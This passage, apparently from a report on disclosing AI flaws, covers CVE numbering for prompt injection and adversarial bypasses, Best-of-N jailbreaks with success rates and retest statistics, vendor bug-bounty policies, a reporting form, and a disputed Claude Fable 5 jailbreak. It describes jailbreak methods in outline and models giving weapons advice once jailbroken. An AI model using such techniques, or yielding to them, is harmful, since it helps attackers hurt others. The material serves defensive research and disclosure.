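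Under one rule, getting past a detection method known to be imperfect should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or the product has a specific fault in how it applies the method. This rule probably excludes many jailbreaks, and probably also an email that merely slipped past Microsoft's injection classifier. EchoLeak was easier to count as a vulnerability because an attacker could use it to take confidential data. In the CVE record, Microsoft classified it as an injection flaw, a category that long predates language models.

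Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own number; otherwise, all the affected products share one. For prompt injection, which case applies depends on whether a company can build a safe assistant on a model that may obey hidden instructions. Microsoft has numbered its Copilot flaws separately, which makes sense if each involved a fault that Microsoft could repair, as EchoLeak did, but less sense for a weakness that every product built on the model inherits.

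The CVE programme's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, and prompt injection is one of its main subjects. According to the minutes of the CVE Board, which governs the programme, the group emphasized that most issues arise in applications that use AI models rather than in the models themselves.

### The Cylance bypass, which got a notice but no number

Cylance, a BlackBerry subsidiary, sold antivirus software that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. On July 18, 2019, the research company Skylight Cyber published a finding that adding certain text to a malicious program usually made Cylance's software classify it as harmless. Cylance says it learned of the flaw that day, and it issued an automatic patch three days later. On August 1, CERT/CC published *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*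 (2019), a notice that ends with the line "CVE IDs: None".

The method reportedly worked on about 85 percent of the malicious files Skylight tested, while Cylance measured 50 percent in its own tests. Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure* reproduces Cylance's statement that the method was not a universal bypass and defeated only one of the product's anti-malware components, in certain circumstances. Cylance removed the file features that were easiest to manipulate, strengthened the model and added checks for tampering. It then told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the flaw.

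CERT/CC disagreed. It expected the patch to stop the published text and make similar tricks harder to find, but it thought the remaining features were "almost certainly" enough for attackers to exploit. Neural networks in other fields had proved easy to deceive, so it did not expect an easy solution and advised customers to keep other kinds of detection. CERT/CC knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make deception harder. It inferred its prediction from fields such as face recognition and had not tested the patched product.

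CERT/CC can assign CVE numbers itself but did not explain in the notice why it hadn't assigned one. The current rule on imperfect detection would support not assigning one, because fooling antivirus software does not by itself give an attacker access to anything. But the rule's exceptions could support assigning one, because Cylance's model relied too heavily on particular strings, a specific fault in one product that the company could at least reduce. CERT/CC was still treating the subject as an open question in 2021. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, includes the question of what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers.

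Other catalogues did give the Cylance flaw a number. Russia's state vulnerability database listed it in October 2019, according to Vulners (2019), and AVID, a database of AI flaws, lists it as AVID-2023-V004. But an administrator whose scanning tool relies on CVE numbers would not have found the flaw.

### Whether a model that works as designed can be at fault

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that responsibility for most attacks on AI lies with whoever builds the application. NVIDIA makes AI chips and releases models, so it has an interest in the answer. In its view, a model that obeys a malicious prompt or repeats its training data is turning inputs into outputs, as its developer designed it to do, and the fault lies with an application that gives attackers too much access or fails to check inputs and outputs. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection,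 where the database correctly runs a command that the website should never have passed on.

NVIDIA proposes two conditions for assigning a CVE number to a model. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and the number must help people find and repair that particular model. NVIDIA thinks almost no attack meets either condition, and that a number would usually only repeat that AI models are vulnerable to known kinds of attack. It makes one possible exception for a model that someone has deliberately corrupted by tampering with its training data, because users can identify those weights and stop using them.

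EchoLeak supports NVIDIA's position. Microsoft assigned the CVE number to Copilot, which it could repair. Copilot's customers could not have acted on a number assigned to GPT-4. The 2023 flaw that exposed the last layer of OpenAI's models also supports that position, since OpenAI and Google mostly closed it by changing their interfaces.

The comparison with SQL injection is weaker, because a company that builds on a language model can't reliably separate commands from data. NVIDIA is therefore asking such companies to prevent something they can't fully control. Memorized training data is an even harder case, because a company that rents a model doesn't know which personal details the weights contain and can't remove them.

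NVIDIA's second test would also have excluded the shared CVE number for the first form of Spectre, because that number covers a weakness of a whole class of processors. The number was still useful, even though Intel and Arm said their processors were working as intended.

NVIDIA bases its case on the part of the CVE definition about confidentiality, integrity and availability, and does not discuss the part about behaviours that violate a security policy. A developer might advertise that a model ignores instructions hidden in web pages, then release an update that follows them far more often. This fault would be in one identifiable version, and the developer could repair it by withdrawing the update. Companies that use the model would want to know about the fault, and a CVE number would help them find out.

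*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes another way to avoid the argument, which is to give machine learning flaws their own disclosure process. People could then send a report to a model's developer without first proving that the model has a security vulnerability. This process would suit memorized personal data or a badly trained update better than EchoLeak, which fitted the existing process well. NVIDIA's position helps in deciding where to send the first report, since the company running the application can usually act fastest. But it is a poor reason for a developer to ignore a report about its model, because application builders can't repair the weights.

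## Repeated-sampling jailbreaks: verifying a report that works only sometimes

Before acting on a report about its model, a developer has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by repeating the finder's steps. In December 2024 researchers from Anthropic and several other organisations published a jailbreak that sends a model the same harmful request thousands of times, with small random changes, until one version gets an answer. On average, a text prompt that had worked once failed about 70 percent of the time when the researchers sent it again. A developer that tries such a prompt only a few times could easily dismiss a valid report, or conclude that an update has fixed a flaw that is still there.

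### Thousands of attempts, each unlikely to work

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Their program randomly changed some of the letters and capitals in a request while keeping it readable, sent it to the model, and had another model grade the answer. It repeated these steps until the grader marked an answer as harmful or it reached N attempts (10,000 for text).

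| Model | Requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts | How often a successful prompt worked again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 15% |

When the researchers made each request once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6 percent of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. These models date from 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

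The first hundred attempts succeeded on 41 percent of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on half of those to GPT-4o, where they cost $9. After that, the attack success rate (ASR) rose more slowly but fairly predictably. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where N is the number of attempts and a and b depend on the model. By this formula, the two success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that each tenfold increase in attempts cut −log(ASR) by nearly half. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

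Progress slows because some requests are much harder than others. If every request had a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt, nearly all would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Those that still failed after 10,000 attempts must have had far lower chances.

Over 500 attempts, randomly changing the request produced 22 times as many successes on GPT-4o as repeating it unchanged. However, Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that separated the successful changes from the unsuccessful ones, so a finder who reports one of these prompts can't explain why it worked.

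Similar methods have continued to work on later models. Ahmed and colleagues used one in 2025 to extract book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 1,000 attempts per request with random changes to the text. They succeeded on 89 or 93 percent of requests to GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the grader, and on 88 or 98 percent of those to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Neither was a leading model in 2026, and the results don't show how well the method works against a company that watches for accounts sending thousands of near-identical requests.

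### Why the same prompt gets different answers

The most familiar reason a jailbreak works only sometimes is sampling, the partly random choice of each token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

In practice, a model run at temperature zero often doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes asking an open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

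The differences came from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives zero, because the 0.1 is rounded away. Subtracting before adding the 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, which may change the rest of the answer. The amount of traffic from other users can therefore affect whether a borderline prompt works.

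When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a later version, which also lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, to repeat an answer exactly at higher temperatures. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers, especially for reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

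Exact replay would let a vendor confirm that a model produced the answer in a report, but it would not show how often other users would get a similar answer. Measuring that frequency requires many tries with different seeds.

Other causes change the success rate itself. A vendor may update a hosted model without changing the model's name, or may retrain the safeguard classifier. A chat product may add the user's saved preferences or earlier conversations to the prompt, so a request that works from the finder's account may fail from an engineer's test account. The success rate can also depend on the access route, as reporters found in 2023 when they tried the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT and on Azure.

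Running more trials averages out the effects of sampling, but not other differences between tests, such as the model version. A finder and a vendor who unknowingly test different versions can each run 1,000 trials and still disagree about how often the jailbreak works.

### How many tries confirm a report

Suppose a prompt works 30 percent of the time, the average that Hughes and colleagues give for text prompts in their main account of the retests. (Elsewhere in the paper they give about 20 and 32 percent.) If a vendor tries it five times, the chance that all five tries fail is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. With nine tries, the chance that all fail drops to about 4 percent.

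If a prompt works with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For this to reach 95 percent, n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − p).

| Success rate per try | Chance that five tries all fail | Tries needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 30% | 17% | 9 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

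These figures assume that tries are independent and that the success rate stays the same. Tries are far from independent at temperature zero, where Hughes and colleagues found that a given prompt tended to work either consistently or hardly ever. Repeating a prompt many times at that setting therefore adds little to the first few results.

A finder can also overestimate how well a prompt works. If a finder tries 1,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1 percent chance of success, about ten will succeed, but each of those still has only a 1 percent chance of working again. The finder should therefore retest a successful prompt before reporting it, and calculate its success rate from the retests alone.

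In a Best-of-N report, the claim about the method is usually more important than the claim that any particular prompt works. A vendor can check the method by rerunning the whole search on the same requests, with new random changes, and comparing the share of requests that succeed with the share the finder reported. The method may work as well as the finder said even if every prompt in the report fails when retested.

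Some vendors set a minimum success rate. OpenAI's safety bug bounty, launched in March 2026, requires prompt injections to be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time and excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). A threshold keeps engineers from spending time on flukes, but a handful of tries can't reliably show whether a flaw meets it. In ten tries, an attack with a true success rate of 40 percent has a 37 percent chance of succeeding at least five times, and one with a true rate of 60 percent has a 17 percent chance of succeeding fewer than five times.

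An attack with a low success rate can also do a lot of harm at scale. If an injection on a web page works one time in twenty and 1,000 people's agents read the page, it will hijack about 50 of the agents.

### How many failures confirm a remedy

One clear success can confirm a report, but a vendor needs many more tries to show that a remedy worked. After n failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 percent confidence, or roughly 3/n when n is large. Nine tries were enough to confirm the prompt that worked 30 percent of the time, but nine refusals after an update would be consistent with a success rate of up to 28 percent.

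With 300 refusals and no successes, the upper bound on the jailbreak's success rate falls to about 1 percent. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, this test would still miss the flaw 74 percent of the time, and an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have a 63 percent chance of success. The vendor would need about 3,000 tries without a success to bring the upper bound down to 0.1 percent. To keep an attacker with 10,000 tries below a 1 percent chance of success, the rate would have to be about one in a million, and showing this would take about three million tries without a success.

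Few vendors will do that for every report, so they also have reason to limit how many tries an attacker gets. If a jailbreak works on 0.1 percent of tries, an attacker whose account the vendor suspends after 50 tries has about a 5 percent chance of success. Attackers can open more accounts, but this takes time and may draw attention.

Forecasting can reduce the amount of testing. The simplest forecast extends each request's observed success rate to further tries, so a request that failed 100 times out of 100 is predicted never to succeed. In one test by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, this forecast predicted that 77 percent of requests would succeed within 1,000 tries, but 93 percent did. Their method, which estimates how success rates vary across all the requests and so allows for some that are low but not zero, predicted 89 percent. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and grader,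 its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simple forecast.

These forecasts depend on assumptions about the hardest requests. Feng and colleagues assumed a distribution that leads to a power law when the number of tries is large. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent changes as the number of tries increases, so no fixed power law holds. Under Biroli's model, extending a power law from a small test would overestimate how many requests still fail after a very large number of tries. Biroli used results from up to 100 altered versions of each prompt to predict the outcome at 10,000 versions. The tests were on small open models and mostly involved adding noise to their internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider can't do to a hosted model. A vendor can reasonably use either method to forecast somewhat beyond its own tests, but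 not to claim that a model is safe against a million tries.

A test of the update should include new variations of the reported prompts, perhaps some that the finder has held back for this purpose, because a vendor that has blocked only the exact prompts in the report will get a perfect score by repeating them. The vendor should also run the same test on the old version. If that version refuses every time too, the test has failed to reproduce the flaw and can't show that the update worked.

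### What counts as a success

These calculations hold only if the finder and vendor agree on which answers are harmful. Hughes and colleagues counted any answer with information relevant to the request as harmful, even if it was incomplete. A vendor might count only answers that would give someone real help, and so find a lower rate from the same outputs.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much results can depend on the grader. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, 100 times without changing the wording. In a separate test with one answer per request, none had succeeded. After 100 tries, a grader that checked only for common refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful. A second grader, which used a language model to judge whether answers were specific and convincing, counted half of the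 requests as successful. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

The gap was even wider for an attack that translated requests into less widely used languages. Across three models, it succeeded 96.0 percent of the time according to the phrase-matching grader and 2.7 percent according to the language model. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal, but they gave an attacker nothing useful.

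The graders' strictness varied with the attack, so it would be a mistake to choose the strictest one and trust it. A third grader, a classifier trained on human preferences, counted 62.7 percent of the translation attacks as successful. It counted no successes for an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, while the language model counted 37.3 percent. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the individual answers, so they could not calculate how often each grader was wrong.

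Even a grader that wrongly marks only 1 percent of refusals as harmful has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm in 300 refusals, so someone has to read the answers it marks as successes. Hughes and colleagues read every apparent jailbreak and rejected some. But their program had already stopped trying those requests when the grader marked a success, which may have made a few models look more resistant than they were.

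Finders and vendors can avoid much of this disagreement by saving the answers and grading them under both definitions. The finder might report that 40 answers broke the vendor's policy and that 12 of those contained useful help. The vendor can then accept that the flaw exists and still dispute how serious it is.

### What a reproducible report contains

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that developers said they need to know the model's version, how the finder accessed it, and the finder's location, which can matter because of local laws. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the paper's survey ask only for the model's name or leave such details to an open-ended field. For a flaw that appears only sometimes, a report also needs the results of repeated tests.

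| What to report | Why the vendor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and mode | A newer version, or one with extended reasoning switched on, may behave differently |
| Access route and location | The chat app, the programming interface and another company's product may have different safeguards |
| Settings and context | Temperature, the system prompt, saved preferences and earlier messages can all change the success rate |
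| Number of tries, including failures | A success in five tries is very different from a success in 5,000 |
| Number of successes, with retests counted separately | Successes from the original search exaggerate how reliable a prompt is |
| Grading rule and saved answers | The vendor can grade the same answers again |
| Date, time and time zone | The vendor can find the requests in its logs, if it keeps them, and check which model and classifier were running |

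If the finder searched for a working prompt, the report should also explain how the search changed the prompts and when it stopped, so that the vendor can test the method as well as the prompts.

A few dozen tries are enough to make a report useful if the finder states how many succeeded. Without that count, the vendor has little to check. A prompt that worked in 12 of 40 new tries is consistent with a true success rate of about 17 to 47 percent. A vendor that gets eight successes in its own 40 tries has roughly reproduced the result, but one that gets none should check whether it tested the same model version, by the same route and with the same settings, before it rejects the report.

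## What vendors do with reports: intake and triage at AI companies

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and received only an automated reply. In July 2026 Mindgard, an AI security testing company, reported jailbreaks to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which did not respond until the BBC asked about them. More than a third of the AI vendors in a 2025 survey had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Google, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties, while OpenAI and Anthropic accept some in special programmes.

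### Reports to xAI, Moonshot and Zed

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, sent his report to the email address that xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) gives for problems with its models. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that he received only an automated reply. He could not tell whether anyone had read the report or whether the company had blocked the jailbreak without telling him, so he did not know when it would be safe to publish.

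Mindgard found that two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, would give advice on biological weapons and assassinations once jailbroken. It emailed Moonshot on July 27, wrote again a week later and published its findings on September 12, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Moonshot made contact only after the BBC approached it for comment in September. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Mindgard asks vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days, and Moonshot missed that deadline by at least four weeks.

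Moonshot then told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was conducting an internal review. It told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. This doesn't contradict Mindgard's report, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still answer once someone jailbreaks it. Moonshot would have to test Mindgard's method to find out whether its models do this. Mindgard showed that the safeguards had failed, but Ghosh points out in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that the researchers did not establish whether the models' advice would work, so it is unclear how much an attacker would have gained.

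The timing also limited what Moonshot could do. It had released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to make the weights public by July 27, the day of Mindgard's first email, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If Moonshot kept to that plan, it could still add safeguards to its own service, but not to copies that other people were running.

Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, had a better experience with Mindgard's reports. Its head of security, John Swanson, said Mindgard had sent reports that the company was "able to act on swiftly", and that the fixes had protected the editor against a class of vulnerabilities. This is Zed's own account, but it comes from a Mindgard product announcement, so it is weak evidence of how fast Zed acted. Zed also had an easier job because it could change its editor's code, while xAI and Moonshot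 would have had to change a model or its safeguards.

### A survey of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers the published policies of a much larger group of companies. The researchers started from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, and merged products from the same company, which left 264 vendors. They searched bug bounty platforms, the web, the standard file where websites list a security contact, and then each company's own site, and found 168 policies. They extracted 422 passages about AI from these policies and sorted them by theme. To test the method, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages, and they largely agreed.

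The remaining 96 vendors, or 36 percent, had no disclosure channel that the researchers could find, not even a security email address. Only 18 percent of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their rules. Among companies that develop models, 48 percent mentioned AI flaws and only 8 percent lacked a channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68 percent had no channel.

Piao and colleagues divided the vendors into three profiles:

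- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These companies tell finders which AI reports they want. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, explain their rules in detail, 29 mostly just list products or types of flaw, and eight, including OpenAI, direct AI issues to a separate contact without offering a reward.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** These companies accept security reports but have not updated their rules to cover AI. For 49 of them, the platform that hosts their programme has added AI categories to its form, so a finder can submit an AI report without knowing whether the vendor wants it.
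- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** This group combines the 96 vendors with no channel and seven that refuse AI reports, at least for now.

The profiles describe what vendors have written, which can differ from what they do. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, is in the silent group, yet it patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent and published an advisory. Cursor handled another report less well, according to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*. Mindgard privately reported that opening a malicious code repository could silently run code on the user's machine. Cursor responded publicly more than six months later, after Mindgard published details of the unpatched flaw, and described the problem as a shared responsibility.

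The survey's percentage for each flaw is a share of the times a policy mentions that flaw, not a share of all 264 vendors.

| Flaw | Mentions in vendors' policies | Mentions that accept reports | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model through its interface) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
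| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17 percent for hallucination, but one in seven is 14 percent. The 27 percent for jailbreaks is three companies, about 1 percent of the vendors surveyed. Most of the other vendors had no written rule on jailbreaks, so a finder would have to ask the vendor.

Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that they defined by their effect on security. Every policy that mentioned access to other people's data or unauthorized actions accepted reports about them. A finder who can show that a prompt injection exposes private mail is therefore more likely to have the report accepted than one who shows only that the model followed a hidden instruction.

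Among vendors that excluded AI flaws, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said such flaws were hard to reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch them. Finders can answer the reproducibility objection most easily, by reporting how many tries succeeded and failed, but further testing will not persuade a vendor that regards harmful output as expected behaviour.

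Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving AI vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports about such content. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates how common these problems are compared with security flaws that vendors repair quietly. Even so, a user who encounters one of these problems usually can't report it through the channel that security researchers use.

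The survey covers rules published up to August 2025, and vendors were changing them quickly. At least twenty companies revised their rules on AI during 2024, and more than fifteen did so in the first eight months of 2025.

### What five large developers accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the rules on jailbreaks again in August 2026, and the first column of rules below follows their account. The second draws on the wording that Piao and colleagues collected in 2025, a comparison of reporting forms by Longpre and colleagues, and the terms of OpenAI's March 2026 safety bounty.

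| Developer | Jailbreaks | Other AI flaws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepts some involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from researchers it admits to a bounty | Accepts prompt injections that work at least half the time |
| Anthropic | Runs a similar bounty, and an open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Invites reports of any safety concern about its models |
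| Google | Excludes them from its bounty and refers users to feedback tools in its products | Accepts three of four categories of prompt attack, and theft of model weights |
| Meta | Excludes them | Excludes problems that finders can't reproduce consistently |
| xAI | Excludes them from its bounty and gives an email address for model problems | Its bounty concentrates on ordinary security flaws |

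Both weapons bounties require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. A researcher who isn't admitted, or who refuses to sign, has no formal way to report a jailbreak for biological weapons to any of these companies. Anthropic's cyber channel, by contrast, takes jailbreak reports from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities.

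Google is one of the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues praise for explaining their rules, but its bounty excludes universal jailbreaks. Google says this is because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, it may be impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely, and fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers to collect these reports through its products.

The first reason makes sense when someone tricks a chatbot into writing insults that only they will read. It makes much less sense for weapons or cyberattacks, where the potential victims are other people. Google is probably right that nobody can prevent every jailbreak, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of them, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment. Even if a complete fix takes years, the team working on it would benefit from knowing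 which attacks currently succeed. The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is a better reason not to promise a reward or a repair date for every one than to refuse reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out what happens next. Users can also file legal complaints through a separate form, where they are asked to explain why the content is unlawful in their country, but Google warns that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither tool lets a finder describe the method behind a jailbreak. The tools may help Google count bad answers, but an engineer who received only the answer would have to work out how the finder got it.

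### Liability as a reason for silence

A company may also have a legal reason not to answer a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could discourage developers from documenting their models' risks, because a written record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If a company confirms that a jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon and someone later uses those instructions, the confirmation could be evidence that the company knew about the problem.

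Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by advanced AI, as evidence that developers worry about liability. OpenAI retreated from that position after public criticism. The testimony shows that at least one developer cares about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. xAI's silence could equally have come from a small safety team or an unread inbox. Silence is also a doubtful legal strategy, since the finder keeps a copy of the report and could show that the company had been warned.

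Finders face legal risks because testing whether a model will produce harmful output can violate the developer's usage policy. Some vendors offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the vendor's rules. This promise may not clearly apply if the vendor has excluded jailbreaks from its programme. Piao and colleagues found safe harbors in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of those that didn't. A researcher without one takes a risk by reporting a flaw under their own name, but Longpre and colleagues found that only three of 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports.

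### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues compared those 12 systems while designing FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting flaws in any AI system. The 12 included forms run by AI developers, government agencies and public databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Some of the experts used early versions of the form to report flaws they had found.

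The team identified five design problems. Many AI researchers did not know the reporting channels existed. The channels defined reportable flaws differently, and their forms asked for different information, with between 7 and 53 fields. Recipients seldom passed reports on, so someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in several forms. Finally, few channels gave guidance on material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children. A finder could commit a crime by attaching such an image to a report as evidence.

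Finders wanted a short form, while the people who would receive the reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI therefore has only six required fields but up to 30 in total, and shows the finder only those relevant to the case. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone exploit it with bad intent?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form stops and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities. Otherwise, it uses the first two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The finder then selects the affected products, and the form suggests recipients based on those products and the kind of flaw. For example, security vulnerabilities can go to CERT/CC, and cases of actual harm can go to incident databases. The finder can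 send the report to any of the suggested recipients or just download it. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

This could save finders a lot of repeated work, but it can't make a vendor respond. FLARE-AI sends some reports to official email addresses, and a company that ignores its inbox could still leave them unanswered. Sending a copy to CERT/CC would at least inform a coordinator experienced in contacting vendors. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe, and the team's list of organizations doesn't include xAI or Moonshot.

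Several organizations have committed to receiving reports from FLARE-AI, but there is little evidence so far of how much people use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who date its release to July 2026, described it a month later as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage.

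### One report from submission to closure

Longpre and colleagues include a completed sample report on the flaw that let customers recover the last layer of OpenAI's models. Carlini and colleagues had reported it to vendors in December 2023. The sample is dated September 2025, long after the repair, but together with the actual case it shows what triage involves when a vendor accepts a report.

The sample names OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected system and lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as the places to notify. Google's API had a similar weakness, but FLARE-AI might not have suggested Google, because it suggests developers based on the products a finder selects. Carlini and colleagues had worked out for themselves which vendors to notify, but a finder who had tested only OpenAI's models would have needed a coordinator's help to do the same. At OpenAI, the report belonged with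 the security team rather than in the form for harmful content, because the attacker was stealing part of a model.

**Validity.** The sample states that the finder recovered the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, and gives their widths. OpenAI could check those widths against its own records without repeating the attack, whereas a jailbreak report would have needed repeated trials. However, the sample names GPT-3.5 Turbo as the affected model and then describes results for the other two. Triage staff should ask what the finder extracted from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

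The sample report rates the flaw as high severity and says it has already caused harm. The second claim is doubtful, because the researchers had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data. OpenAI could reasonably have reclassified the report as a vulnerability that an attacker might exploit. It could also have argued for a lower rating, since nobody can run a model from its last layer alone. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says developers often dispute the severity of its findings, even though FAR.AI has contacts inside many of them. The companies usually make the final decision, and several have begun to develop a common scale, but only for cyber jailbreaks.

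The team that maintained the API was the right owner for the report because it could act without retraining the model. If a customer's chatbot had exposed the same information, the finder might have written to the customer first. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in that position either forward reports to the model's developer or tell finders which models they use and where to report flaws in them.

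The finder needs to know that the vendor has received the report, whether it accepts the flaw as real, and when it expects to act. Piao and colleagues found a concrete response time in 65 percent of policies that mentioned AI. The vendor can also ask the finder to withhold details, as OpenAI did with the widths of its GPT-3.5 models. A vendor that rejects a report should explain why, so that the finder can correct a mistake, approach a coordinator or decide to publish. xAI gave Barton-Cooper no reason.

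**Closure.** The sample report proposes publication within 30 days. Google and OpenAI took about 90 days to restrict their interfaces, so the finder would probably have published before either company had acted. Before closing such a report, the vendor should repeat the attack on the changed interface, tell the finder the result and agree with them on what to publish. A slower version of the attack was still possible, so the accurate status would be "mitigated". If the vendor recorded it as "fixed", it might tell the next person who reported the slower version that it had already dealt with the problem.

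## Claude Fable 5, 2026: a disputed jailbreak report and a scale for severity

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with strong safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Three days later it withdrew the model from all customers because the US government had restricted its export. The government had acted after hearing of a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Officials treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it minor. There was no accepted scale for rating a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, and an industry body released a similar one in November.

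### From release to suspension

Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. The company had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so it relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep those skills from the public.

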